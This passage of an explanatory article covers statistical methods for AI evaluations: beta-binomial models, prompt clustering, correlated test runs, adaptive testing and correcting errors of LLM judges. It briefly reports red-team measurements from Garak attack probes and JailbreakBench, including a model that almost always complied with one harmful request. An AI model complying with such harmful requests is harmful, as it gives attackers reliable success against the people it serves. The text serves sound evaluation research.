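In simulations with few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between two success rates had coverage well below their target, including the one that took pairing into account. In some further tests, the Bayesian intervals had an advantage over the paired non-Bayesian ones mainly when the two rates differed, and performed about equally well when the rates were equal. A Bayesian analysis that ignored the pairing was also reasonable, though generally less accurate than the paired one, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend it as an easier alternative.

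### Evidence from real evaluations

HiBayES, a framework by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, combines the two kinds of statistical model. In one of its three examples, four language models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI assistants whose tasks require several steps and tools. Each model attempted every task ten times, and two models ran with different amounts of reasoning, which gave 11,650 results. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed.

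Luettgau and colleagues fitted a logistic model with effects for the language model, difficulty, reasoning effort and task. They then fitted a beta-binomial version, in which the logistic part predicts an average and the actual success rate varies around it. They estimated that the beta-binomial version would predict new data better, and they recommend it for tests of agents. o3-mini succeeded more often with more reasoning effort at every level of difficulty, and o1 did so on all but the hardest tasks.

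Luettgau and colleagues also treat the comparison as formal evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the beta-binomial model fit the data better than a model without reasoning effort. But that simpler model also uses an ordinary binomial distribution, so either difference could explain its worse fit. The estimated effects of reasoning are better evidence. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent if the interval for one lies within the interval for the other. This can happen just because one model has little data and a very wide interval, so an evaluator should look at the posterior for the difference instead.

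In 2026, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap of individual items, a cluster bootstrap and the Bayesian models from HiBayES. The first two methods ignore the structure of the data and gave biased estimates of performance, which could lead to false claims of significant differences. The cluster bootstrap accounts for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On an agent benchmark, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability is useful when each task is expensive to run, but it doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior would keep even a wrong estimate stable.

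Other evaluations have found the same extra variation. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* adds one parameter to the *Rasch model*, in which the log odds of success are the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The parameter lets results vary more than a binomial distribution allows, and it markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. Evaluators can therefore often ignore the extra variation when ranking agents, but not when testing whether two agents really differ.

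*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI tools can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, reached a similar result with repeated passes over the same code. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch model predicted held-out results better by 155 units of log probability, with a standard error of 21. Adding a parameter for how well each vulnerability separates strong tools from weak ones did not improve the predictions.

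This extra variation has at least two possible explanations. An agent may be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability and the task's difficulty predict. Or runs made together may share something temporary, such as a slow server. If each agent attempted each task in a single batch, both explanations produce the same counts. To tell them apart, the evaluator would have to repeat the same agent and task on other days. A success rate that changes between batches would suggest the conditions of the run, rather than the agent, as the cause.

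### When the groups are unknown

All of these methods need to know which results belong together. Runs of the same prompt are easy to group, but a benchmark may also contain many near-copies of one prompt without saying so. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the text. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that software calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
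2. Draw a number of clusters from a prior that centres on about half the number of prompts, and merge the most similar prompts until that many clusters remain.
3. Give each cluster a single success rate with a uniform prior, update it on all the runs in the cluster, and average the rates with equal weight for each cluster.
4. Weight the draw by how probable the results are under that grouping, and repeat.

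Llewellyn and colleagues applied this method to four kinds of attack from Garak, a tool that probes language models for weaknesses. They ran every prompt 25 times on each of two small models. Counting prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method also predicted results on held-out prompts with errors 4% to 73% lower.

The factor of 5.6 is the number of prompts divided by the number of clusters, which amounts to counting each cluster as one sample. If ρ within clusters of that size were 0.5, the overstatement would be a factor of only 3.3.

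Many of the clustered model's intervals are much narrower than the ordinary ones, although a method that finds fewer independent samples should normally give wider intervals. For one attack on the Mamba model, the ordinary interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%. The clustered model gave 24% to 28% with one measure of similarity and 25% to 26% with another.

The two intervals differ mostly because they describe different things. Llewellyn and colleagues' model averages only over the clusters in the benchmark and has no distribution for new ones. Its intervals therefore include the noise in the runs, which is small with 25 runs per prompt, and some uncertainty about the grouping, but not the variation between clusters that matters for new attacks. With ten clusters whose success rates had a standard deviation of 40 points, that variation alone would give the new-cluster rate a standard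 error of about 13 points.

The intervals thus describe a version of the fixed-benchmark rate that weights every cluster equally, regardless of size. Equal weighting makes sense if near-copies are an accident of how someone built the benchmark, but less sense if common requests have more variants because people make them more often. A model for new clusters could keep Llewellyn and colleagues' grouping, draw the cluster rates from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), and estimate θ, the mean failure rate across clusters.

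Some of the intervals look too narrow, even for the fixed benchmark. In a simpler model used for comparison, all the prompts share one success rate, and the published interval for the same attack is 31% to 31%. Llewellyn and colleagues list 58 prompts for this type of attack, or 1,450 runs, which would give a 95% interval of about 29% to 33% at a shared rate of 31%.

The choice of grouping also adds uncertainty that the intervals don't seem to include. For an attack that asks the Pythia model to repeat a word forever, one measure of similarity gave a success rate of 67% (interval 64% to 69%), and the other gave 73% (interval 70% to 76%). Evaluators who use this method should try at least two measures and report the result from each.

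Similar wording doesn't guarantee correlated failures, and two prompts with little text in common may fail together because they use the same broken software environment. Embeddings of the prompts wouldn't reveal this.

### Checking the model

A *posterior predictive check* tests whether a fitted model could have produced data like those observed. The evaluator repeatedly draws parameters from the posterior and simulates a dataset the size of the real one, then compares some feature of the simulated and real data. The feature should be one the model wasn't directly fitted to match, since almost any model will reproduce the average failure rate.

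For the tool-error row, the number of prompts without a failure is a good quantity to check. The real data have 17. If the runs were independent, simulated datasets would have about 10 on average, and hardly any would contain a prompt with seven failures. Datasets simulated from the beta-binomial model have about 16, and around half of them contain a prompt with at least seven failures. The data are clearly inconsistent with independent runs and consistent with the beta-binomial model, although with only three failing prompts, the check has little power to detect problems with that model.

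Zhou and colleagues made a similar check on their programming problems. They fitted a beta distribution to the mean and variance of each model's success rates and used it to predict the share of problems the model would solve in all five runs. On the data used for fitting, the predictions were off by 1.0 percentage points on average, so the beta distribution had about the right shape. When they fitted it to half of the problems and predicted the other half, the error was 7.9 points, compared with 7.7 for assuming that both halves had the same share. A well-fitting distribution can't remove the uncertainty that comes from which problems are in the benchmark.

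Checks can also expose a prior that is too restrictive. In the GAIA example, the prior for the standard deviation of the task effects strongly favours values below 1, with most of its weight near or below 0.5. Data from 165 tasks can outweigh this prior, but data from 20 prompts with few failures may not, and the model could then badly underestimate how many prompts have high failure rates. If prompt effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average failure rate were 6%, only about 1 prompt in 100,000 would fail seven or more times in ten. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, which would reveal this problem.

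A suspected grouping that the model leaves out is also worth checking. Suppose the 20 tool-error prompts came from five templates, with four prompts each, and the three prompts with failures share a template. Data simulated from the beta-binomial model would rarely show failures concentrated in one template like this. Treating templates as the groups raises the clustered standard error from 3.8 to 5.4 percentage points, and even that estimate is unreliable because it rests on five groups, only one of which had any failures. A Bayesian model with template effects would depend heavily on its prior for the same reason. The only good remedy is to write prompts from more templates.

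## When one outcome affects the next test

The models of prompt variation assume that the order of the runs doesn't matter once we know each prompt's failure rate. But order matters if something carries over from one run to the next. An agent may save a wrong note to its memory and rely on it later, or leave a broken file in a folder the next run uses. In a long session, it may make a mistake early and then build on it.

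A language model's earlier errors can make it more likely to err again. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one per turn. They replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Because the researchers set the error rate, the difficulty of the earlier turns can't explain this. Accuracy also fell somewhat over a long session when the history was fully correct.

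Past errors also affected larger models, but not models that reason before they answer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this result alongside evidence that chat models don't recover after a wrong turn in a conversation. Reasoning models are now common, so past errors may matter less than they did. Reasoning won't necessarily help if the problem is in the test environment, such as an expired login.

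Testers can produce the same pattern, because they often try variations of a failure as soon as they find it. This puts failures next to each other in the record even if the system starts afresh each time.

In the fictional evaluation, one prompt with a tool error failed in 7 of its 10 runs. Suppose these were the last seven. If order didn't matter, all 120 ways of placing seven failures among ten runs would be equally likely, so this order would have a 0.8% chance. The evaluator should suspect that something broke in the fourth run and stayed broken. The seven failures would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, and the prompt might not be difficult. Resetting the environment after every run is the best protection. Randomizing the order of runs across prompts also helps, because a lasting fault then affects many prompts instead of raising the failure rate of just one.

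### The Klotz model

The statistician Jerome Klotz published a simple model of this kind of dependence in 1973. It has two parameters: x is the overall failure rate, and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. These two values also determine q, the probability that a failure follows a success, because the overall rate must stay at x from one run to the next:

x = xλ + (1 − x)q, so q = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)

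If λ equals x, the runs are independent. If λ is larger than x, failures cluster, and if it is smaller, failures and successes alternate more than they would by chance. The correlation between one run and the next is (λ − x)/(1 − x).

For a record of n successes, the first run must succeed, and then each of the other n − 1 runs must succeed after a success. The probability of this is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

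The table is for a system with a true failure rate of 1%. Its last column gives the number of runs needed for the chance of seeing no failures to fall below 5%.

| λ | Average length of a burst of failures | Chance of no failures in 300 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 1 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 591 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 73% | 2,956 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 96% | 29,558 |

With λ = 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average. The overall rate is still 1%, so bursts are rare, and a test of 300 runs will usually miss them all. Seeing no failures in 300 runs gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1.0% if the runs are independent, but 8.8% if λ is 0.9. We can't tell from these runs which bound is right, because λ describes what happens after a failure and none occurred.

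A record with failures does contain information about λ. Suppose two agents each fail in 12 of 300 runs. The first agent's failures are scattered, with no two in a row. The second agent's failures form a single burst in the middle, so 11 of the 12 were followed immediately by another failure and λ is about 0.92. Both agents have an observed failure rate of 4%, but the second agent's rate is much less certain. If c is the correlation between successive runs, the design effect in a long sequence is about (1 + c)/(1 − c). For the second agent this is 23, so its 300 runs give about as much information about its failure rate as 13 independent runs.

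More runs still help here, whereas repeating the same few prompts soon stops being useful. In the Klotz model, the correlation between runs fades as they get further apart. For the second agent, runs 50 places apart have a correlation of only about 0.01.

### Finding the least favourable prior

An evaluator who has seen no failures could put a prior on λ, but it would be hard to justify and would strongly influence the result. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the beliefs the evaluator can defend. Many different priors will satisfy these beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that the system is good enough.

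Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied this method to the Klotz model. Their assessor wants to know whether the failure rate is below some required bound, and starts with four beliefs:

1. The failure rate x has a complete, continuous prior distribution.
2. Successive outcomes have some stated probability of being negatively correlated (λ below x).
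3. They have some stated probability of being positively correlated (λ above x).
4. The probability of negative correlation is no larger than the prior probability that the system meets the bound, and the probability of positive correlation is no larger than the prior probability that it doesn't.

None of these beliefs specifies which systems have correlated outcomes. The least favourable prior therefore assigns all the positive correlation to systems that miss the bound and gives them λ = 1. A system with λ = 1 that passes its first test will pass every later one. The prior assigns the negative correlation to systems that meet the bound, which makes them slightly less likely to produce a clean record.

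Salako and Zhao used a bound of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, a target from the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. They tried three priors for the failure rate: Beta(2, 20,000), Beta(1, 10,000) and Beta(0.1, 1,000). All three have a mean of 1 in 10,000, but the assessor's initial confidence that the system meets the bound is 60% under the first, 63% under the second and 83% under the third. In each case, the assessor gave a 5% chance that a failure makes failure on the next demand more likely, and a 5% chance that it makes it less likely.

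At first, the worst-case confidence was close to the confidence under independence. As failure-free tests accumulated, the confidence under independence approached 100%, but the worst-case confidence peaked and then fell towards zero. The two stayed close for longest under the third prior, which began with the most confidence in the system. Their formula gives these values for the second prior:

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Worst-case confidence |
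|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

Surprisingly, a million successes can reduce confidence in a system. If tests are independent, only a system with a tiny failure rate is likely to pass a million of them, and the prior gives such tiny rates little probability. A bad system with λ = 1 passes any number of tests with almost the same probability as it passes one. As successes accumulate, the bad system therefore becomes a more likely explanation relative to a good system with independent tests. Salako and Zhao prove that worst-case confidence eventually falls to zero if the assessor has any doubt about positive correlation, however small. Doubt about negative correlation has no noticeable effect.

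The same thing can happen with the number of runs in a typical AI evaluation. With a bound of 1%, a Beta(1, 100) prior and the same 5% doubts, worst-case confidence peaks at about 83% after roughly 220 runs without a failure. After 1,000 such runs, it falls to 65%, barely above the initial 63%.

### Whether the worst case is too extreme

One objection is that λ = 1 implies that the first test determines the outcome of all the others, which is hard to believe of an agent that starts each run in a fresh environment. Another is that the least favourable prior changes with the number of tests, so the falling confidence doesn't describe how any one person would learn from the data.

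Salako and Zhao defend the method as a sensitivity check. If the worst-case confidence is close to the ordinary one, the assessor can assume independence without much risk. If it is far lower, the assessor should look for evidence against dependence before relying on the clean record. Some realistic situations also look like λ = 1. The tests may all be too easy, or the software that checks results may not detect failures. In either case, the record would stay clean however long testing continued.

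This defence is convincing as long as nobody treats the worst case as an estimate. How much dependence the evaluator can rule out also matters a lot. Suppose, in the example with a 1% bound, regular resets made it safe to assume λ is at most 0.9. The worst-case confidence would then be about 84% after 1,000 clean runs and 99% after 5,000, instead of 65% and 28%. Even a rough limit on how long a fault can persist is therefore more useful than thousands of further runs without such a limit.

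The theorem covers only tests without failures. A sequel, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), allows for failures and requires less detailed prior beliefs. Salako and Zhao find that a system with a few failures can eventually justify more confidence than one with none. A record that contains both failures and successes rules out λ = 1, so a long run of later successes counts in the system's favour again. But reaching that greater confidence can take a very large number of successes, and each additional failure raises the number considerably, especially if the failures are consecutive.

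The sequel also shows how sensitive the results are to small doubts about independence. In one example with 100,000 failure-free tests, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0047% if the tests are certain to be independent, but 10% if there is a 0.35% probability that they are positively correlated.

Confidence doesn't collapse if the system might have no faults, because a perfect system would also pass every test. If the assessor starts with 70% confidence that there are no faults and a 5% doubt about positive correlation, worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%. Such initial confidence may be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system. Salako and Zhao don't think it is reasonable for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and it is hardly more plausible for an agent based on a language model.

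The Klotz model assumes that each outcome depends only on the one before and that the failure rate never changes. It therefore can't represent a software update that changes the failure rate, or a long session in which errors become steadily more common, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

### Worst cases with independent tests

Conservative inference can require far more testing even when trials are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) assumes independence but allows for failures in the record. An assessor divides the possible failure rates into a few ranges and states only the probability that the true rate lies in each. The method then finds the lowest probability of passing a given number of future tests that is consistent with those statements.

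With a uniform prior, 4,602 tests without a failure give a 99% probability of passing the next 46. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and higher. Reaching the same 99% then required 46,861 tests without a failure, about ten times as many. The worst-case prior can concentrate all the probability of the top range on a single failure rate, here about 1 in 4,200. A system with this rate is more likely to pass many tests without a failure than one with a higher rate, but it still has a meaningful chance of failing in the next 46. If the record contains nine failures, the worst-case prior requires about five times as many tests as the uniform prior.

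The method can give even more pessimistic results. If the assessor uses only two ranges and the system fails once, the worst-case probability of passing future tests is zero, however many successes there are. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too conservative, because it shows which unfavourable claims the assessor's evidence is too weak to exclude. That is fair, but a probability of zero doesn't help the assessor decide whether to use a system, so in practice the assessor has to find evidence for more detailed beliefs.

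They also point out that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that is worst for predicting the next 46 tests isn't generally the worst for setting an upper bound on the failure rate.

After fixing the fault behind a failure, developers may restart the test count from zero. Earlier research that Salako and Muhammad discuss found it more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing. With a uniform prior, one failure then raises the total number of tests required from 4,602 to 9,229.

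### Choosing tests from earlier results

Even if runs don't affect one another, earlier results may affect which test comes next. An evaluator might rerun a prompt because it failed, or stop testing one because it hasn't failed. The posterior for each prompt's failure rate is still the same as if the same results had come from tests chosen in advance.

The reason is that the probability of the whole record splits into two parts:

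P(record | rates) = P(choices | earlier results) × P(outcomes | rates)

The first part describes how the evaluator picked each test. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026) explain in *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* that these choices can't depend directly on the true rates, because nobody knows them. They depend only on past data and perhaps a random number. The first part is therefore the same for every candidate rate and cancels when the posterior is rescaled. With a uniform prior, one failure in four runs gives Beta(2, 4), whether the evaluator planned four runs or stopped at the first failure.

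For this to work, the choice of prompts must depend only on recorded results. It doesn't work if a tester tries prompts privately and records only the ones that fail, or picks prompts because of unrecorded near misses. It also doesn't work if runs share memory or files, because an outcome then depends on more than the prompt's own failure rate.

The pooled failure rate, which divides all failures by all runs, lacks this protection. In the fictional evaluation, suppose the evaluator takes the prompt that failed in 7 of 10 runs, runs it 90 more times, and sees 63 more failures. The 95% posterior interval for that prompt narrows from 39–89% to about 60–78%. But the pooled rate for the tool-error row rises from 6% to 26% (75 failures in 290 runs), although the agent hasn't changed. The average of the 20 prompts' observed rates is still 6%, because it gives every prompt the same weight.

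A prompt's observed failure rate can also be misleading. Suppose an evaluator runs each prompt until it fails, up to ten times. For a prompt with a true failure rate of 10%, the observed rate will average about 24%, because an early failure ends the test before later successes can lower the rate. The posterior is correct on average over prompts whose true rates follow the prior, but it can be wrong for prompts with a particular true rate.

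Credible intervals may have poor coverage after adaptive testing. Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, prove that with enough data the prior usually stops mattering, even if earlier results determined what to test. But the intervals can still contain the true value less often than they should, for example when an experiment runs in batches and favours whichever of two equally good options looks better. The prior's influence can also fade very slowly, because a rule that chooses tests efficiently rarely tests the options that look worse.

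An analyst who doubts the prior can estimate it from many prompts, as partial pooling does. Adusumilli and colleagues show that this remains valid after adaptive testing if the analyst fits the prior by maximum likelihood, even without knowing how the tester decided what to run. They applied the method to 61 online experiments by the fashion retailer ASOS, whose rules for stopping experiments are secret. Their main results assume normally distributed outcomes, which is a reasonable approximation in large samples but may not be for a prompt with ten runs and no failures. They also warn against treating the number of runs as separate evidence about the true rate. That number already depends on the results, so doing so in effect uses the same data twice.

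### Using fewer runs

Adaptive testing can save a lot of money when each run is expensive. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method that keeps a Beta posterior for each prompt in a fixed set and estimates how many prompts have a success rate above some threshold, such as 95%. If F is the posterior probability that a prompt's rate is below the threshold, the variance of this count is the sum of F(1 − F) over all prompts. Before each run, the method calculates how much running each prompt once more would be expected to reduce the variance, and chooses the prompt with the largest reduction.

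In the fictional evaluation, the evaluator might want to count the prompts that fail more than 10% of the time. With uniform priors, the four kinds of prompt in the tool-error row compare as follows:

| Failures in 10 runs | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% | Variance | Expected reduction from one more run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.215 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.211 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
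| 7 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The next run should go to a prompt that has never failed. A tester looking for failures would probably rerun the prompt that failed seven times, but its failure rate almost certainly exceeds 10%, so another run would add nothing to this count.

Kher and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks by storing at least 100 outputs per prompt and simulating 1,000 evaluations from them. The method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through the prompts in order on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld and GAIA, and less than half as many on MT-Bench, which compares the answers of two chatbots. A variant called Thompson sampling was slightly less efficient. It predicts the next outcome from a random draw from the posterior instead of the posterior mean. These savings measure how quickly the method approaches the result from all the stored outputs,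 and that result is itself an estimate.

The method showed no clear saving on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests that the model should refuse. The model refused most of them nearly every time, and confirming that a refusal rate exceeds 95% takes many runs per request. With a threshold of 80% or lower, those requests could be confirmed after a few runs, and the method saved 54% to 84% by concentrating on the uncertain ones.

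Repeated runs also revealed problems that a single run would miss. On GAIA, the agent answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in one run, but probably only about 6 questions had a success rate above 90%. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the harmful requests less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request would succeed on almost every attempt.

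The method can also compare two systems. It adds up the expected reductions for both and then runs both on the chosen prompt, so neither gets more runs on the hard prompts. In a simulation with a very small budget, this identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts. An evaluator could use the same rule to compare runs with and without a tool error, if the same prompts are used in both conditions.

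Kher and colleagues assume a fixed set of independent prompts, so their method does not cover prompts outside the benchmark. The savings apply to counting prompts above a threshold and may not carry over to estimating an average failure rate.

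## When the judge mislabels failures

The calculations for the fictional evaluation so far assume that every label is correct. Reading hundreds of transcripts by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another language model, the *judge*, to decide which runs failed. A judge misses some failures and flags some successful runs as failures. When failures are rare, these false alarms usually distort the estimated failure rate more than misses do, because there are many more successful runs to mislabel.

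Two numbers describe the judge. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a run that failed. Its *specificity* is the probability that it doesn't flag a run that succeeded, and one minus the specificity is the false-alarm rate. If θ is the true failure rate, a share θ of runs can produce correct flags and a share 1 − θ can produce false alarms. The flagged rate is therefore

q = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

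Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and the true failure rates are 6% and 2%:

| Condition | True failure rate | Failures flagged | False alarms | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 6% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| No tool error | 2% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The true risk ratio is 3, but the ratio of the flagged rates is 1.7. The risk difference shrinks less, from 4 percentage points to 3.5, because false alarms add almost the same amount to the rate in each row.

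Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. With the unrounded flagged rates, it returns exactly 6% and 2%. The denominator is *Youden's J*, the judge's probability of flagging a failure minus its probability of flagging a success. Here J is 0.87. When J is close to zero, the flags contain almost no information, and dividing by J magnifies any error in the flagged rate.

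Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for J. If 2% of runs fail, a judge that never flags anything is right 98% of the time but has a J of zero.

Some real judges are about as good as the one in this example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. Other judges do much worse. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about harmful responses. Humans found harm in 146 cases (2.9%). The grader missed 76 of these and raised 233 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its flags were wrong.

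### Errors that depend on the condition

The example so far assumes that the judge is equally good in both conditions. Suppose instead that the agent fails in 2% of runs with or without a tool error, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% with a tool error and 3% without one. The judge then flags 6.7% of runs with a tool error and 4.7% of runs without one. This difference of 2 percentage points comes entirely from the judge, and collecting more runs would make it look more certain without removing it.

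A judge might wrongly label a transcript with a tool error as a failure because it contains words such as "error" and "failed". In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 143 of the grader's 233 false alarms were reactions to particular words, and 118 of the 233 concerned violence.

Correcting both rows with the same error rates doesn't fix the problem and can make it worse. An evaluator who measured the judge on a mixture of both conditions might use an average false-alarm rate of 4%. The corrected failure rates would be 3.1% with a tool error and 0.9% without one. The ratio would rise from 1.4 in the raw flags to 3.6 after correction, although the true ratio is 1.

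*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real data. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points lower with one judge and 11.5 points lower with the other. Applying the same correction to both models increased the errors, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points lower, and neither 95% interval included zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen (0.38 and 0.53).

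Sharing one correction across conditions isn't safe just because a test finds no difference in the judge's J between them. In Fiedler's results for mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind the other model when the two were almost exactly equal.

The same problem affects safety research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,442 samples checked by humans, warns that an attack can seem more successful just because judges wrongly flag the text it produces as harmful. A model can also seem safer because its style of answering makes judges miss harmful content.

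### Estimating the judge's error rates

The evaluator can estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some runs and comparing their labels with the judge's, but these estimates are uncertain too. Suppose people have identified 100 failures and 100 successes in each condition, and the judge flagged 90 of the failures and 3 of the successes. With uniform priors, sensitivity has a Beta(91, 11) distribution and the false-alarm rate has a Beta(4, 98) distribution. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 8%, so false alarms alone could explain every flag in the fictional data.

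To include this uncertainty in the failure rate estimate, the evaluator can use importance sampling again. For each draw, they sample θ from its prior and the two error rates from their Beta distributions, then use all three to compute the flagged rate q. If the judge flagged k of n runs, the draw's weight is q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k).

In the fictional evaluation, a judge with these error rates would typically flag about 16 of the 200 runs with a tool error and 9 of the 200 without one. The table treats runs as independent to isolate the effect of the judge's errors.

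| Labels | Rate after a tool error | Rate without a tool error | Probability of a higher rate after tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 3.5% to 10.2% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 0.98 |
| From a judge with known error rates | 2.3% to 11% | 0.2% to 6% | 0.92 |
| From a judge with estimated error rates | 0.7% to 11% | 0.1% to 7% | 0.81 |

The last row uses a separate labelled sample for each condition. If the evaluator could assume that the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, one sample would be enough and the probability would be about 0.9. The false-alarm rate would then cancel out of the comparison, since θ₁ − θ₀ = (q₁ − q₀)/J. But the evaluator needs labels from both conditions to check that assumption, because labels from runs without a tool error can't show how the judge behaves when there is one.

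*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) uses this kind of model to reanalyse a survey of coronavirus antibodies in California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. If the test's specificity were exactly 99.5% and its sensitivity exactly 80%, the estimated infection rate would be about 1.3%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. But the specificity estimate came from 401 people known not to have had the virus, 2 of whom tested positive. Allowing for that uncertainty gives a 95% interval from 0% to 1.8% for the infection rate, so all the positive results might have been false.

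They also used partial pooling to let the test's error rates vary between studies. With only three studies of sensitivity, a weak prior on this variation gave an interval of 0% to 16% for the infection rate. A stronger prior narrowed the interval to 0.1% to 2.1%. An evaluator with only two conditions would depend on the prior even more.

The Bayesian calculation also avoids impossible estimates. If the judge flagged only 4 of 200 runs, the correction formula with a 3% false-alarm rate would give a failure rate of −1.1%. Flor, Weiß and colleagues compared Bayesian and traditional methods in simulations in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020). The Bayesian intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while most traditional ones contained it much less often. Most of the traditional methods treated the test's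 error rates as known. A newer non-Bayesian interval that allowed for uncertainty in those rates did about as well as the Bayesian one.

### How many labels, and which ones

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt that newer interval to language-model judges. They start from an approximate variance. Writing Se for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate, it is

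Var(θ) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of judged runs, m₀ the number of labelled successes and m₁ the number of labelled failures. Judging more runs reduces only the first term. With 100 labels of each kind, the standard deviation of the tool-error rate is 2.9 percentage points for 200 judged runs and would still be 1.9 points if the number of judged runs were unlimited.

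When failures are rare, the second term is much larger than the third, so most labels should go to successful runs. For the tool-error row, the best split is about nine successes for every failure. Splitting 200 labels this way instead of equally would reduce the standard deviation from 2.9 to 2.7 points. A random sample of runs would come close to this split.

If people are already labelling a random sample, the evaluator could ignore the judge and use the failure rate in that sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge helps. For the example judge and a true failure rate of 6%, correcting an unlimited number of judged runs gives a variance about 23% lower than using the human labels alone. At a true failure rate of 2%, the human labels alone have about half the variance of the corrected estimate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between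 pairs of answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone.

A better method uses the labels twice. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the failure rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to the judge:

θ = labelled failure rate + λ × (flagged rate in all runs − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose people find 5 failures in 100 randomly chosen runs with a tool error. The judge flagged 7 of those 100 runs but 8.2% of all runs, so the sample probably contained slightly too few failures. To correct for this, the method multiplies the 1.2-point difference by a weight λ and adds the result to the human estimate. The best weight for this judge is about 0.65, which raises the estimate from 5% to 5.8%. A worse judge gets a smaller weight. With unlimited judged runs, this method could reduce the variance of the human-only estimate by at most 57% when the failure rate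 is 6% and at most a third when it is 2%.

In Fiedler's biology example, a version of this method with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. The method needs a random sample from each condition. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled runs fail more or less often than the rest, for instance because the evaluator added extra failures. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity still works then, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

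For rare failures, it also makes sense to check every flagged run by hand, since there would be only about 25 in the fictional evaluation. Removing the false alarms leaves an expected rate of θ × sensitivity, which would be 5.4% and 1.8% in the two conditions, so the ratio would be 3 again. The evaluator would still need to check some unflagged runs, because the ratio is right only if the judge misses the same share of failures in both conditions.

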